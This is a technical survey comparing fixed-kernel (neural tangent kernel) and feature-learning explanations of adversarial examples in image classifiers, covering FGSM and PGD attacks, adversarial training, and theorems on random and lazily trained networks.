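# Is feature learning needed to explain adversarial examples? Fixed-kernel and feature-learning analyses compared

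## Adversarial examples, tangent kernels and learned features

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that an otherwise accurate machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the best-known cases, the input is an image. An attacker uses a network's gradients to change each pixel of a photograph by less than a viewer would notice, and the network then mislabels a photograph it had classified correctly, often with high confidence. Other networks often misclassify the altered photograph too, even if they have a different architecture or were trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues described both effects in 2014, and researchers have disagreed about the cause ever since.

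Many of the proven results about adversarial examples concern neural networks in a simplified setting called the kernel regime, where training only adjusts the weights on a fixed set of functions of the input. Networks in practical use also change these functions as they train. This is called feature learning, and many researchers credit it with most of what deep networks do well. An explanation of adversarial examples that leaves it out may therefore not apply to practical networks. Whether it does depends partly on definitions, including that of "feature", which has two meanings that papers often conflate.

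### Attacks, robust accuracy, transfer

Take a classifier with a real-valued output $f(x)$ whose sign is the predicted label, inputs $x$ with $d$ coordinates, and labels $y = \pm 1$. An adversarial example for $f$ at a correctly classified input $x$ is a point $\tilde x = x + \delta$ with

$$\|\delta\| \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{sign}\, f(\tilde x) \ne y .$$

The attacker's budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation $\delta$. Work on images mostly measures $\delta$ by its largest coordinate in absolute value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), whereas theorems often use Euclidean length (the $\ell_2$ norm). The two can differ greatly in high dimension. If every one of the $d$ coordinates changes by $\epsilon$, the $\ell_\infty$ norm is $\epsilon$ but the $\ell_2$ norm is $\epsilon\sqrt d$.

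The strongest attack picks the $\delta$ within budget that raises the loss $L(f(x+\delta), y)$ the most. Finding it exactly is usually intractable. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss by its first-order expansion in $x$. If each coordinate may move by at most $\epsilon$, the best move on that approximation is the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

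$$\tilde x = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient.

Goodfellow and colleagues also offered an explanation of why such a crude step works. For a linear model $f(x) = w\cdot x$, the step changes the output by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, and this sum grows with the number of coordinates. If $d = 10{,}000$, every weight has size 0.01 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the attack shifts the output by 1. Random noise of the same size per pixel shifts it by only about 0.01, because the contributions mostly cancel. The output itself is only about 1 for inputs with entries of order one and random signs. In their experiment, a logistic regression model told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, but its error rate rose to 99% when FGSM moved every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0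 to 1, a large step that still leaves the digits readable.

The explanation applies to deep networks only if their output is roughly linear in the input between $x$ and $\tilde x$. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different linear pieces of the network, with significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This refutes the literal version of the claim, but the arithmetic for linear models is unaffected. A weaker version may well hold for deep networks, because the slope of the output can change many times along a line and still stay roughly the same.

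Iterating the gradient step gives a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls the result back to the nearest point within budget of the original $x$. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found many distinct local maxima with nearly equal loss. On that basis they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better. It is a conjecture from experiments, with no proof behind it, and they say that isolated worse points could exist.

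Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within budget:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\, y f(x+\delta) > 0 \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|\le\epsilon \,\big].$$

In practice, researchers run one particular attack and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. The accuracy they report is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

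An adversarial example $\tilde x_f$ computed against one model $f$ transfers if it also fools another model $g$. One can measure transfer as the probability that $g(\tilde x_f)$ has the wrong sign, given that $\tilde x_f$ fools $f$ and $g$ classifies the clean input $x$ correctly. Many papers instead report $g$'s error rate on all $\tilde x_f$.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, with $\theta$ for all the weights of the network, the goal is

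$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta), y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation attacks the current model, and the outer minimisation trains the model on what the attack finds. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on an equal mixture of the clean loss and the FGSM loss, which cut a network's error on FGSM examples of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Examples made against the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while examples made against the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. Gains were smaller on harder data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best model of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under PGD in 2017.

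### Two meanings of "feature"

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $\phi$ from inputs to real numbers, scaled to mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it correlates with the label,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,\phi(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0,$$

and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within budget,

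$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

A useful non-robust feature passes the first test, with $\rho$ bounded away from zero, but fails the second for every $\gamma \geq 0$. A classifier in their framework takes the sign of a weighted sum of features. Ordinary training rewards only correlation with the label, so it will put weight on both robust and non-robust useful features, and an attacker can then flip the non-robust ones. In their account, adversarial examples transfer because two models trained on similar data are likely to pick up similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that flips those features fools both models.

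A two-pixel toy problem shows how this works. The first pixel equals the label $y$ in 90% of cases and $-y$ in the rest, and the second pixel always equals $0.1y$. An attacker can change each pixel by up to $\epsilon = 0.2$. The first pixel is a robust feature because its correlation with the label is 0.8 and the attacker can lower that only to 0.6. The second pixel, rescaled to variance one, has a correlation of 1, which the attacker can turn into $-1$. Any linear classifier with perfect accuracy must weight the second pixel so heavily that its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that uses only the first pixel is 90% accurate with or without the attack.

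The other meaning of "feature" comes from kernel methods. A model that is linear in its weights has the form $f(x) = \phi(x)\cdot\theta$, where the vector of functions $\phi(x)$ is its feature map. Learning features in this sense means changing $\phi$. In the toy problem, the feature map is the two pixels, and training does not change it. The classifier still relies on a useful non-robust feature, and adversarial training could make it robust by shifting weight to the first pixel without changing the map. Reliance on non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues therefore does not show whether a classifier has learned features in the kernel sense.

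The literature is not careful about this. *Ignition Phase* (2025), a paper on faster adversarial training, attributes vulnerability "from a feature learning perspective" to over-reliance on non-robust features in the data, which is a claim about the data and about what the model uses, and is silent on whether any feature map moved. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, defend the hypothesis of Ilyas and colleagues, that perturbations carry class-specific features, with a proof set in the kernel regime. There the two senses come apart completely. And Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, split the predictions of fixed kernels into component functions and found many that predict the label well and collapse under attack. (They score usefulness by accuracy where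 Ilyas and colleagues use correlation; little hangs on the difference here.)

The data-based definition is permissive. Ilyas and colleagues concede that one could construct a "useful non-robust feature" by adding a useless fragile function to a useful robust one. They argue that real cases are not like this, based on experiments, chiefly one in which networks learn from mislabelled adversarial examples. They also grant in a footnote that the definition need not cover every adversarial example, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on this point. That paper uses the term "data features" to avoid the ambiguity, and it separately defines "adversarial bugs" as inputs that exploit a blind spot of one particular set of weights without adding or removing any data feature.

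### The tangent kernel

A neural network is not linear in its weights, so it has no feature map in the kernel sense until one linearizes it. Expand the output to first order around the current weights $\theta_t$:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_t) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t)\cdot(\theta-\theta_t).$$

On this approximation the network is linear in the functions $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t)$, one for each weight, and these make up its feature map. Now take one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ on the squared loss $\tfrac12\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$ over the $n$ training inputs. The weights move by $\eta\sum_i (y_i - f(x_i))\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_t)$. Substituting this into the expansion gives the change of output at any input $x$, whether or not $x$ is in the training set:

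$$f_{t+1}(x) - f_t(x) \approx \eta\sum_{i=1}^n \Theta_t(x,x_i)\,\big(y_i - f_t(x_i)\big),$$

$$\Theta_t(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_t).$$

The function $\Theta_t$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. It measures how far an error at $x_i$ moves the output at $x$.

The approximation is linear in the weights but generally far from linear in the input, because the gradients depend non-linearly on $x$. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation concerns linearity in the input, so the fact that a network is in the kernel regime does not automatically confirm it.

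For a two-layer network with $m$ hidden neurons one can see what the kernel consists of. Let

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{s=1}^m a_s\,\max(0, w_s\cdot x),$$

with output weights $a_s = \pm1$ that stay fixed while the hidden weights $w_s$ train. The gradient with respect to $w_s$ is $a_s x/\sqrt m$ if neuron $s$ is active on $x$ and zero otherwise, so

$$\Theta(x,x') = (x\cdot x')\times\big(\text{share of neurons active on both } x \text{ and } x'\big).$$

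The feature map holds $m$ copies of the input, each switched on or off by a neuron. It changes only if neurons switch.

If the kernel stays at its initial value $\Theta$ throughout training, the step equation becomes a linear differential equation for small learning rates, and one can solve it. For a network whose output starts at zero, with $X$ for the training inputs and $\mathbf y$ for their labels,

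$$f_t(x) = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta t\,\Theta(X,X)}\big)\,\mathbf y .$$

Here $\Theta(X,X)$ is the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs. As $t$ grows, the exponential vanishes, leaving $\Theta(x,X)\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\mathbf y$. This is kernel regression, which makes predictions from the similarities between $x$ and the training inputs. The error along an eigenvector of $\Theta(X,X)$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ decays as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, so training fits the labels fastest along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

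### When the kernel stays fixed

Jacot and colleagues proved that as all hidden layers of a fully connected network grow wider, the kernel at initialization, which is random because the weights are, converges to a deterministic limit. This limit depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. They also proved that the kernel stays at this limit during training. The lecture notes *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) attribute the deterministic limit to the law of large numbers. This is clear from the formula in the two-layer case, where the kernel contains an average over $m$ independent neurons.

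The tangent kernel stays constant even though the network learns. Each hidden weight vector gets a gradient of order $1/\sqrt m$ and moves about that far. Only neurons already within about $1/\sqrt m$ of their switching point can switch, and they make up about a $1/\sqrt m$ fraction of all neurons. The output still changes by order one, because each of the $m$ neurons contributes a change of order $1/m$ and these changes add up.

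The result depends on the factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front of the sum. Practitioners usually omit such factors and shrink the initial weights instead, which gives the same functions at initialization but different gradients. Under that usual parametrization, the initial kernel diverges as width grows, according to the survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022). A smaller learning rate compensates for this. Jacot and colleagues note that their version with learning rate 1.0 behaves much like a conventional network of width 100 with learning rate 0.01.

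Width is in any case only one way to get there. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argue that what matters is scale. Multiply the output of almost any smooth model by a large number $\alpha$, with the output arranged to be zero at the start. To change the output by one unit the weights now need to travel only about $1/\alpha$, and over so short a distance the gradients hardly turn. Their theorem, for a fixed training time and with the loss divided by $\alpha^2$, is that the weights move by $O(1/\alpha)$ and the output stays within $O(1/\alpha)$ of the output of the linearized model. They call this lazy training. For the squared loss their criterion is

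$$\|f(\theta_0) - \mathbf y\|\ \frac{\|D^2 f(\theta_0)\|}{\|D f(\theta_0)\|^2} \ll 1,$$

where $Df$ and $D^2f$ are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. In words: training is lazy if the outputs have a short way to go, respond strongly to the weights and bend little. For two-layer networks with a prefactor $\alpha(m)$ the left side is at most of order $m^{-1/2} + (m\,\alpha(m))^{-1}$, so a prefactor of $1/\sqrt m$ leads to lazy training at large width. A prefactor of $1/m$ does not, and leads to a different infinite-width limit in which the neurons go on moving.

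Lazy and feature-learning ("rich") training are ends of a range. A common measure of where a network sits on it compares the kernel matrices $K$ and $K'$ on the same inputs at two moments of training:

$$S(K,K') = 1 - \frac{\langle K, K'\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|K'\|},$$

with the entrywise inner product and its norm. The distance is 0 if one matrix is a multiple of the other and 1 if they are orthogonal. It ignores overall scale by design, so it registers rotation of the kernel and misses growth.

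### One function, two regimes

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solve exactly a model small enough to follow by hand, the network $f(x) = a\,(w\cdot x)$ with one hidden neuron and no non-linearity. Its gradient is $w\cdot x$ with respect to $a$ and $a x$ with respect to $w$, so with equal learning rates

$$\Theta(x,x') = a^2\, x\cdot x' + (w\cdot x)(w\cdot x').$$

Take two-dimensional inputs that are whitened (the sum of $x_i x_i^\top$ over the training set is the identity), let the target be the first coordinate $x_1$, and start from $w = 0$. Then $w$ only ever moves along the first axis. Writing $u$ for its first coordinate and choosing units of time so that the learning rate is 1, gradient descent with tiny steps follows

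$$\dot a = u\,(1 - a u), \qquad \dot u = a\,(1 - a u).$$

Multiplying the first equation by $a$ and the second by $u$ gives equal right-hand sides, so $a^2 - u^2$ keeps its starting value $a_0^2$. Training ends at $au = 1$. These two conditions determine the final weights, $a^2 = \tfrac12\big(a_0^2 + \sqrt{a_0^4 + 4}\big)$ and $u^2 = 1/a^2$, and therefore the final kernel.

| Starting $a$ | Kernel before training | Kernel after training | Kernel distance | Function learned |
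|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100\,x\cdot x'$ | $100.01\,x\cdot x' + 0.01\,x_1x_1'$ | about $10^{-9}$ | $x_1$ |
| 0.1 | $0.01\,x\cdot x'$ | $1.005\,x\cdot x' + 0.995\,x_1x_1'$ | about 0.05 | $x_1$ |

When training starts from $a = 10$, the kernel barely changes. When it starts from $a = 0.1$, the kernel grows a hundredfold and gains a second term, almost as large as the original one, that singles out the coordinate that matters for the task. This second run has clearly learned a feature, yet the kernel distance is only 0.05, and it levels off near 0.051 even as the starting $a$ shrinks to zero. A small kernel distance is therefore weak evidence that no feature was learned.

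The two trained networks compute the same function, so they are equally robust. For both, the smallest perturbation that flips the prediction at $x$ has size $|x_1|$ in either norm, and every attack that works on one works on the other. We therefore can't infer anything about a network's robustness from its training regime alone, whether lazy or rich.

The training regime can affect robustness through its implicit bias, the tendency to favour one function when many fit the training data. This bias may differ between rich and lazy training. Kunin and colleagues cite earlier work on diagonal linear networks (each input coordinate passes through its own pair of weights) in which rich training tends towards the fitting solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm and lazy training towards the one with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm. For a linear function with coefficients $\beta$, the $\ell_\infty$ distance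 from a point $x$ to the decision boundary is $|f(x)|/\|\beta\|_1$. All fitting solutions give the same output on training points, so the rich solution is safer against $\ell_\infty$ attacks on those points. The comparison can change with a different architecture or norm.

### Four questions

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) studies wide two-layer networks whose hidden weights have stayed within order $1/\sqrt m$ of their random starting values. It proves that, on inputs of length one, a single gradient step of length about $1/\sqrt d$ typically flips the prediction. Fixed features are therefore enough to produce adversarial examples, and feature learning is not necessary for them. But the proof is not evidence that fixed features describe the networks people actually use. Those networks could be fragile for another reason instead,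 or as well.

The evidence on the second claim is mostly unfavourable. Chizat and colleagues trained two widened image networks on CIFAR-10, first normally and then with the output scale set so high that training was effectively linear. Normal training reached 89.7% and 91.0% test accuracy, while the linearized versions reached 61.7% and 56.7%. They quote 82% to 84% for other methods with fixed representations. Part of the gap is an optimisation problem, since the linearized networks did not fit even their training data (61.0% and 55.0% accuracy), and a linearized network with a specially designed architecture had reached 77.4% in other work. These accuracies are also for clean images, and a kernel that predicts labels worse than the network might still predict the network's adversarial examples tolerably well.

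So the question whether feature learning is needed splits into four, and there is no reason to expect one answer to all of them.

- Why do adversarial examples exist? A proof with frozen features is enough to show that feature learning is not required, although it may not identify the cause in any given trained network.
- Which perturbations work? This asks for directions, and existence proofs do not help much with it. A kernel fixed before training would have to yield perturbations that fool the network after training, and do so about as well as perturbations computed from the trained network itself.
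- Why do they transfer? Two networks might share fragile directions because of their common architecture and data, in which case a fixed kernel could account for it, or because training led both to similar learned features.
- How do networks become robust? In the two-pixel problem, reweighting fixed features was enough. It is an open matter at this point whether the feature map of a realistic network at initialization contains anything robust enough to put the weight on, or whether adversarial training has to build it.

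## Why random and barely trained networks are easy to fool

A classifier does not have to learn anything to have adversarial examples. Take the linear function $f(x) = w\cdot x$, draw each weight from a standard normal distribution, and feed it an input $x$ of length one. The output is then also a standard normal number, so its typical size is 1. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is $w$, which has $d$ entries of size about 1 and therefore a length close to $\sqrt d$. Moving $x$ along the gradient changes the output by $\sqrt d$ per unit of distance. To bring the output to zero, the attacker needs a step of length

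$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt d},$$

and any longer step flips the sign.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so $d = 3072$ and $\sqrt d \approx 55.4$. The step is about 0.018, or 1.8% of the length of the input. For an input with an unusually large output of 2, the step is about 3.6%.

The argument is complete for a linear function, whose gradient is the same everywhere, but for a network it also requires that the gradient change little over the length of the step.

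### One step on a random two-layer network

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved all three premises for the same two-layer network as before, with prefactor $1/\sqrt m$ and random weights. They begin with an inequality that holds for almost any function. Step along the gradient, just far enough that a linear function would change by $\eta$. The real change differs from $\eta$ by at most $|\eta|\rho$, where

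$$\rho = \sup_{\|\delta\| \le |\eta|/\|\nabla f(x)\|} \frac{\|\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

is the largest relative change of the gradient within reach of the step. (To prove it, integrate the slope along the step.) Now take $\eta = -2f(x)$. A linear function would go from $f(x)$ to $-f(x)$, and the sign of the real function still flips as long as $\rho < 1/2$.

With standard normal hidden weights and $\|x\| = 1$, each neuron contributes a number of order 1 with a random sign. The $m$ contributions add up to order $\sqrt m$, and the prefactor $1/\sqrt m$ brings the output back to order 1. About half of the neurons are active on $x$, and each of these adds a random vector $\pm w_s/\sqrt m$ of length about $\sqrt{d/m}$ to the gradient, giving it a total length of about $\sqrt{d/2}$. The output and the gradient are both smaller than the linear model's by a factor of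 $\sqrt 2$, so the minimum step at $d = 3072$ is again about 1.8% of the input.

The third premise takes the most work to prove, because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. Over a step of length 0.036, twice the minimum, in a direction that does not depend on the weights, only about 1.1% of the neurons switch. This changes the gradient by about 15% of its length, well below the permitted half. But an attacker picks the direction after looking at the weights, so Bubeck and colleagues have to bound the change for every short $\delta$ at once. They lay a fine grid over the ball of possible perturbations and bound the probability of failure at each grid point. The number of grid points is exponential in $d$, and the grid must get finer as the network gets wider. For ReLU, they therefore require the width $m$ to be at least of order $d\log^2 d$ and at most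 about $\exp(d^{0.24})$.

Bubeck and colleagues present the result as a theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity hypothesis, but it confirms only the weaker version, that the network is nearly linear. In a random network with 100,000 neurons, more than a thousand switch on or off during the step from the original input to the adversarial one. The two inputs therefore lie in different linear pieces, but the slope is nearly the same in both. The proof applies only to random weights, so it doesn't establish whether trained networks are nearly linear in this sense.

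The attack direction hardly depends on the input. For ReLU, Bubeck and colleagues note that an attack can use $\sum_s a_s w_s$, which is the same for every $x$, instead of the gradient. By the averages above, a step in this direction must be about 1.4 times as long as a gradient step. So a random network has a single "universal" perturbation that works on most inputs, up to its sign.

Their experiments agree with the theory. They drew 100 random networks of each size, attacked 100 random inputs on each, and searched for the smallest step that flips the sign, up to a cap. With one hidden layer and both $d$ and $m$ above 50, every attack succeeded. This result is less informative than it looks, because for a ReLU network with $d = 50$ the cap allows steps about twice as long as the input. The better evidence is that the average smallest step and the gradient's length both stayed roughly constant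 as $d$ and $m$ grew. The inputs have length $\sqrt d$, so a constant step shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ relative to the input. The same held for networks with up to six hidden layers.

### Random networks of other shapes

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) began this line of work. Its attack takes many small gradient steps, and its proof requires an unusual architecture in which every layer is vanishingly narrow compared with the one before it. The proof shows that the gradient stays large everywhere near $x$, not that the network is nearly linear there. Inactive neurons effectively delete columns from the weight matrices, but a random matrix that strongly reduces dimension keeps its rank even after losing most of its columns. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore keeps making progress even as the gradient's direction changes, and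 flips the sign of the output within a distance of $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ times a logarithmic factor.

Daniely and Schacham's corollary holds for any distribution of inputs. Earlier theorems, by Fawzi and colleagues among others, concern inputs spread so evenly over a high-dimensional space that every classifier with reasonably balanced classes has adversarial examples. Those theorems therefore cannot explain errors on tasks that humans perform robustly. Daniely and Schacham show that a random network has adversarial examples even where a robust classifier exists.

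*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the near-linear argument to any fixed number of layers and a wide range of widths, using one gradient step. The relative size of the step is still of order $1/\sqrt d$, but the constant grows exponentially with depth. The theorem is asymptotic, and its proof assumes that the narrowest layer is wider than $(\log w)^{240L}$, where $w$ is the width of the widest layer and $L$ is the number of hidden layers. With the other constants set to one, a network with one hidden layer and equal widths throughout would have to be wider than $10^{700}$. The paper also shows that some limit on depth is necessary. If depth grows polynomially with $d$, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples because its prediction hardly ever changes.

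Later work has removed some of these restrictions. Bubeck and colleagues left open the case of networks with exponential width, which matters here because the kernel regime is usually defined by letting the width go to infinity. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a theorem for two-layer networks that requires only that the input dimension $d$ and the width $m$ both go to infinity, which suggests that the earlier limit on width came from the method of proof. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies convolutional networks, for which Daniely and Schacham had conjectured an analogous result.

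### Every network near a random one

A random network classifies no better than chance, so one may doubt that its weaknesses matter. Wang and colleagues answer this by proving a statement about all networks near a random one. Fix an input $x$ of length one, then draw the initial weights. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the following holds simultaneously for every choice of hidden weights with

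$$\|w_s - w_{s,0}\| \le \frac{C_0}{\sqrt m} \quad\text{for all neurons } s:$$

one step of length $C_2/\|\nabla f(x)\|$, which is of order $1/\sqrt d$, flips the network's prediction at $x$. The constants $C_0$ and $C_2$ do not depend on $m$ or $d$. The width has to satisfy $d^{2.4} \le m \le \exp(d^{0.24})$, up to further constants.

In the proof, the combined movement of all $m$ neurons within the radius changes the output by at most $C_0$ and directly changes the gradient by at most $C_0$. The few neurons that switch also affect the gradient, by an amount of order $\sqrt d / m^{1/4}$. In high dimension and at large width, both changes to the gradient are small compared with its initial length of $\sqrt{d/2}$, and Wang and colleagues show that a length of at least $\sqrt d/4$ remains. Training within this radius can therefore set the output to any moderate value, and so fit the labels,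 but it cannot remove the steep random slope present at initialization.

A corollary extends the result from single inputs to whole distributions. If each input escapes attack with probability at most $\gamma$, the expected share of inputs that escape is also at most $\gamma$, and by Markov's inequality that share exceeds one tenth with probability at most $10\gamma$. So with probability at least $1 - 10\gamma$, every network within the radius has a robust error (one minus its robust accuracy) of at least 0.9 for perturbations of order $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. This holds for any data distribution on the unit sphere. If a network gives different answers at $x$ and $x+\delta$, one of them is wrong whatever the label is, so the bound holds even for networks with high clean accuracy.

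Multiplying all hidden weights by the same positive number leaves every prediction unchanged. Wang and colleagues use this to extend the theorem from the ball around the initial weights to the cone of all positive multiples of weights in that ball. The cone includes networks whose weights have grown much larger overall.

### Does adversarial training help near initialization?

The theorem applies to all weights inside the ball, however they were found. An algorithm may use the training data, the labels and any number of attacks, but if it stops inside the ball, the resulting network is still easy to fool. This is true even of adversarial training, because the ball contains no robust network.

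This appears to clash with *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019), which proves that adversarial training of a wide network near its initialization succeeds. Gao and colleagues first show that adversarial training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust training loss achievable within a radius $R$ of the initial weights. They then show that if the function space of the infinite-width tangent kernel contains a function that fits the training labels robustly, a wide enough network within some radius $R$ also fits them robustly. They assume that such a function exists, and defend this by noting that many of these kernels are universal, meaning that combinations of them can approximate any continuous function.

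Wang and colleagues deny that their result contradicts that of Gao and colleagues. They say that Gao and colleagues assume a robust solution exists rather than prove it, and bound the error only on training points. Wang and colleagues add that their own theorem may suggest the assumption is false, if one ignores some "potentially unimportant" differences between the two settings.

At least one of these differences matters. Gao and colleagues initialize neurons in pairs with the same hidden weights and opposite output weights, so the initial output and its gradient with respect to the input are zero everywhere. The network therefore starts without the steep random slope that the theorem of Wang and colleagues depends on.

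A small example shows how much this changes. Suppose the classes are separated by a direction $u$ of length one, so that $u\cdot x$ is clearly positive for one class and clearly negative for the other. Move every neuron by $a_s C_0 u/\sqrt m$, which is within the permitted radius. About half of the neurons are active on any input, so the output changes by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\cdot\frac m2\cdot\frac{C_0\, u\cdot x}{\sqrt m} = \frac{C_0}{2}\,u\cdot x .$$

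With paired neurons, this is the entire output, apart from an error that vanishes as the width grows. The smallest perturbation that fools the network then has length about $|u\cdot x|$, however large $d$ is. With independent neurons, the same movement leaves the initial random function in place, and a perturbation of order $1/\sqrt d$ is again enough to fool the network. The two networks have the same architecture, their weights moved equally far, and their features stayed nearly fixed, but only the one with independent neurons is fragile.

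The two theorems also differ in the radius. Wang and colleagues hold the radius $C_0$ constant and assume $d$ is large. Gao and colleagues take the data as given and let the radius $R$ be as large as the robust solution requires, which they say is exponential in $d$ in general. They describe their existence result as only qualitative guidance. Both theorems can therefore be true, and the suggestion that the assumption is false goes too far.

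In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) proved, rather than assumed, that a robust ReLU network exists near initialization if the training points are far enough apart relative to the attacker's budget. For a fixed degree of separation, the required width is polynomial in $d$ and $n$. Their initialization is unpaired, but its scale has a similar effect because both the initial output and its gradient shrink like $m^{-1/3}$, while the trained part of the output stays of order one. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, likewise trace part of the fragility of lazily trained networks to badly scaled random initialization.

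Gao and colleagues bound only training error, but *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023) proves that, in its setting, adversarial training near initialization, stopped early, gets arbitrarily close to the best robust test error any classifier could reach, for general data. The proof assumes an attacker who always finds the worst perturbation during training, which no practical attack guarantees. If this theorem and Wang and colleagues' theorem are both correct, the weights must either move more than a fixed $C_0/\sqrt m$ from initialization or start with a smaller random part.

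This also limits what one can say about kernel regression. The formula $\Theta(x,X)\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\mathbf y$ describes a lazily trained network whose output starts at zero. If the network starts from a random function $f_0$ instead, training to convergence gives

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(\mathbf y - f_0(X)\big).$$

The correction cancels $f_0$ at the training inputs but generally not its slope around them. Wang and colleagues' theorem applies to this second predictor. Their proof does not establish whether the first predictor is fragile, which depends on the kernel and the data.

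### How far the theorem reaches

Taken literally, the width condition rules out every network in use. If the unspecified constants are set to one, then for $d = 3072$ the width must be at least $d^{2.4}$, about 230 million, and at most $\exp(d^{0.24})$, about 960, which is impossible. A width can satisfy both limits only once $d$ reaches about three million, roughly the number of values in a 1000 × 1000 pixel colour photograph, and the network then needs more than $10^{15}$ hidden neurons.

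The upper limit is probably an artefact. Bubeck and colleagues say that a small change to their proof would allow any exponent below 1/2 in place of 0.24. With an exponent of 0.49, the range would open below $d = 200$. But their remark is about random networks, and Wang and colleagues do not extend it to trained ones.

For smaller networks, the evidence has to come from experiments. Wang and colleagues trained two-layer networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with images resized to between 25 and 784 pixels and widths from 1,000 to 100,000. They stopped training when any neuron had moved further than $C_0/\sqrt m$, with $C_0$ between 10 and 40. Every network had a test error below 1%. The gradient's length grew roughly like $\sqrt d$, and the smallest gradient step that flipped a prediction shrank roughly like $1/\sqrt d$ relative to the input, consistent with the theorem. If the theorem's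 constants are one, it covers none of these networks, so the behaviour seems to be much more general than the proof.

They then used adversarial training and pulled the weights back into the ball after every step. With $m = 1000$ and $C_0 = 10$, robust accuracy under PGD was high for small perturbations but fell to zero just above a size of $5/\sqrt d$. A rough estimate gives a similar threshold. Half of the neurons are active, so training can raise the output to about $C_0/2 = 5$, and dividing by a gradient of length $\sqrt{d/2}$ gives about $7/\sqrt d$. The constant matters in practice, because at $d = 784$ a perturbation of $5/\sqrt d$ is 18% of the input's length, about ten times the 1.8% in the opening example.

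Robustness improved when the weights could move further. For $d = 784$ and perturbations of size 0.2, robust accuracy was zero when the permitted movement was small and rose sharply once it passed about $25/\sqrt m$. Beyond that point the networks withstood PGD completely. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that robustness "may require going beyond the lazy regime".

Their numbers fit another explanation better. A threshold of $25/\sqrt m$ shrinks with width at the same rate that defines their lazy regime, only with $C_0 = 25$ instead of 10. At a width of 100,000, it would let each neuron move by 0.08, and at most about 6% of the neurons could switch between active and inactive on a given input, so the feature map would barely change. The network seems to need enough movement to outweigh the initial slope, which takes a $C_0$ that grows with $\sqrt d$ (28 here). The experiment therefore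 does not show that robustness requires new features. It also does not show that robustness is possible without them on harder tasks, since zeros and ones are about the easiest pair of digits to separate and PGD gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.
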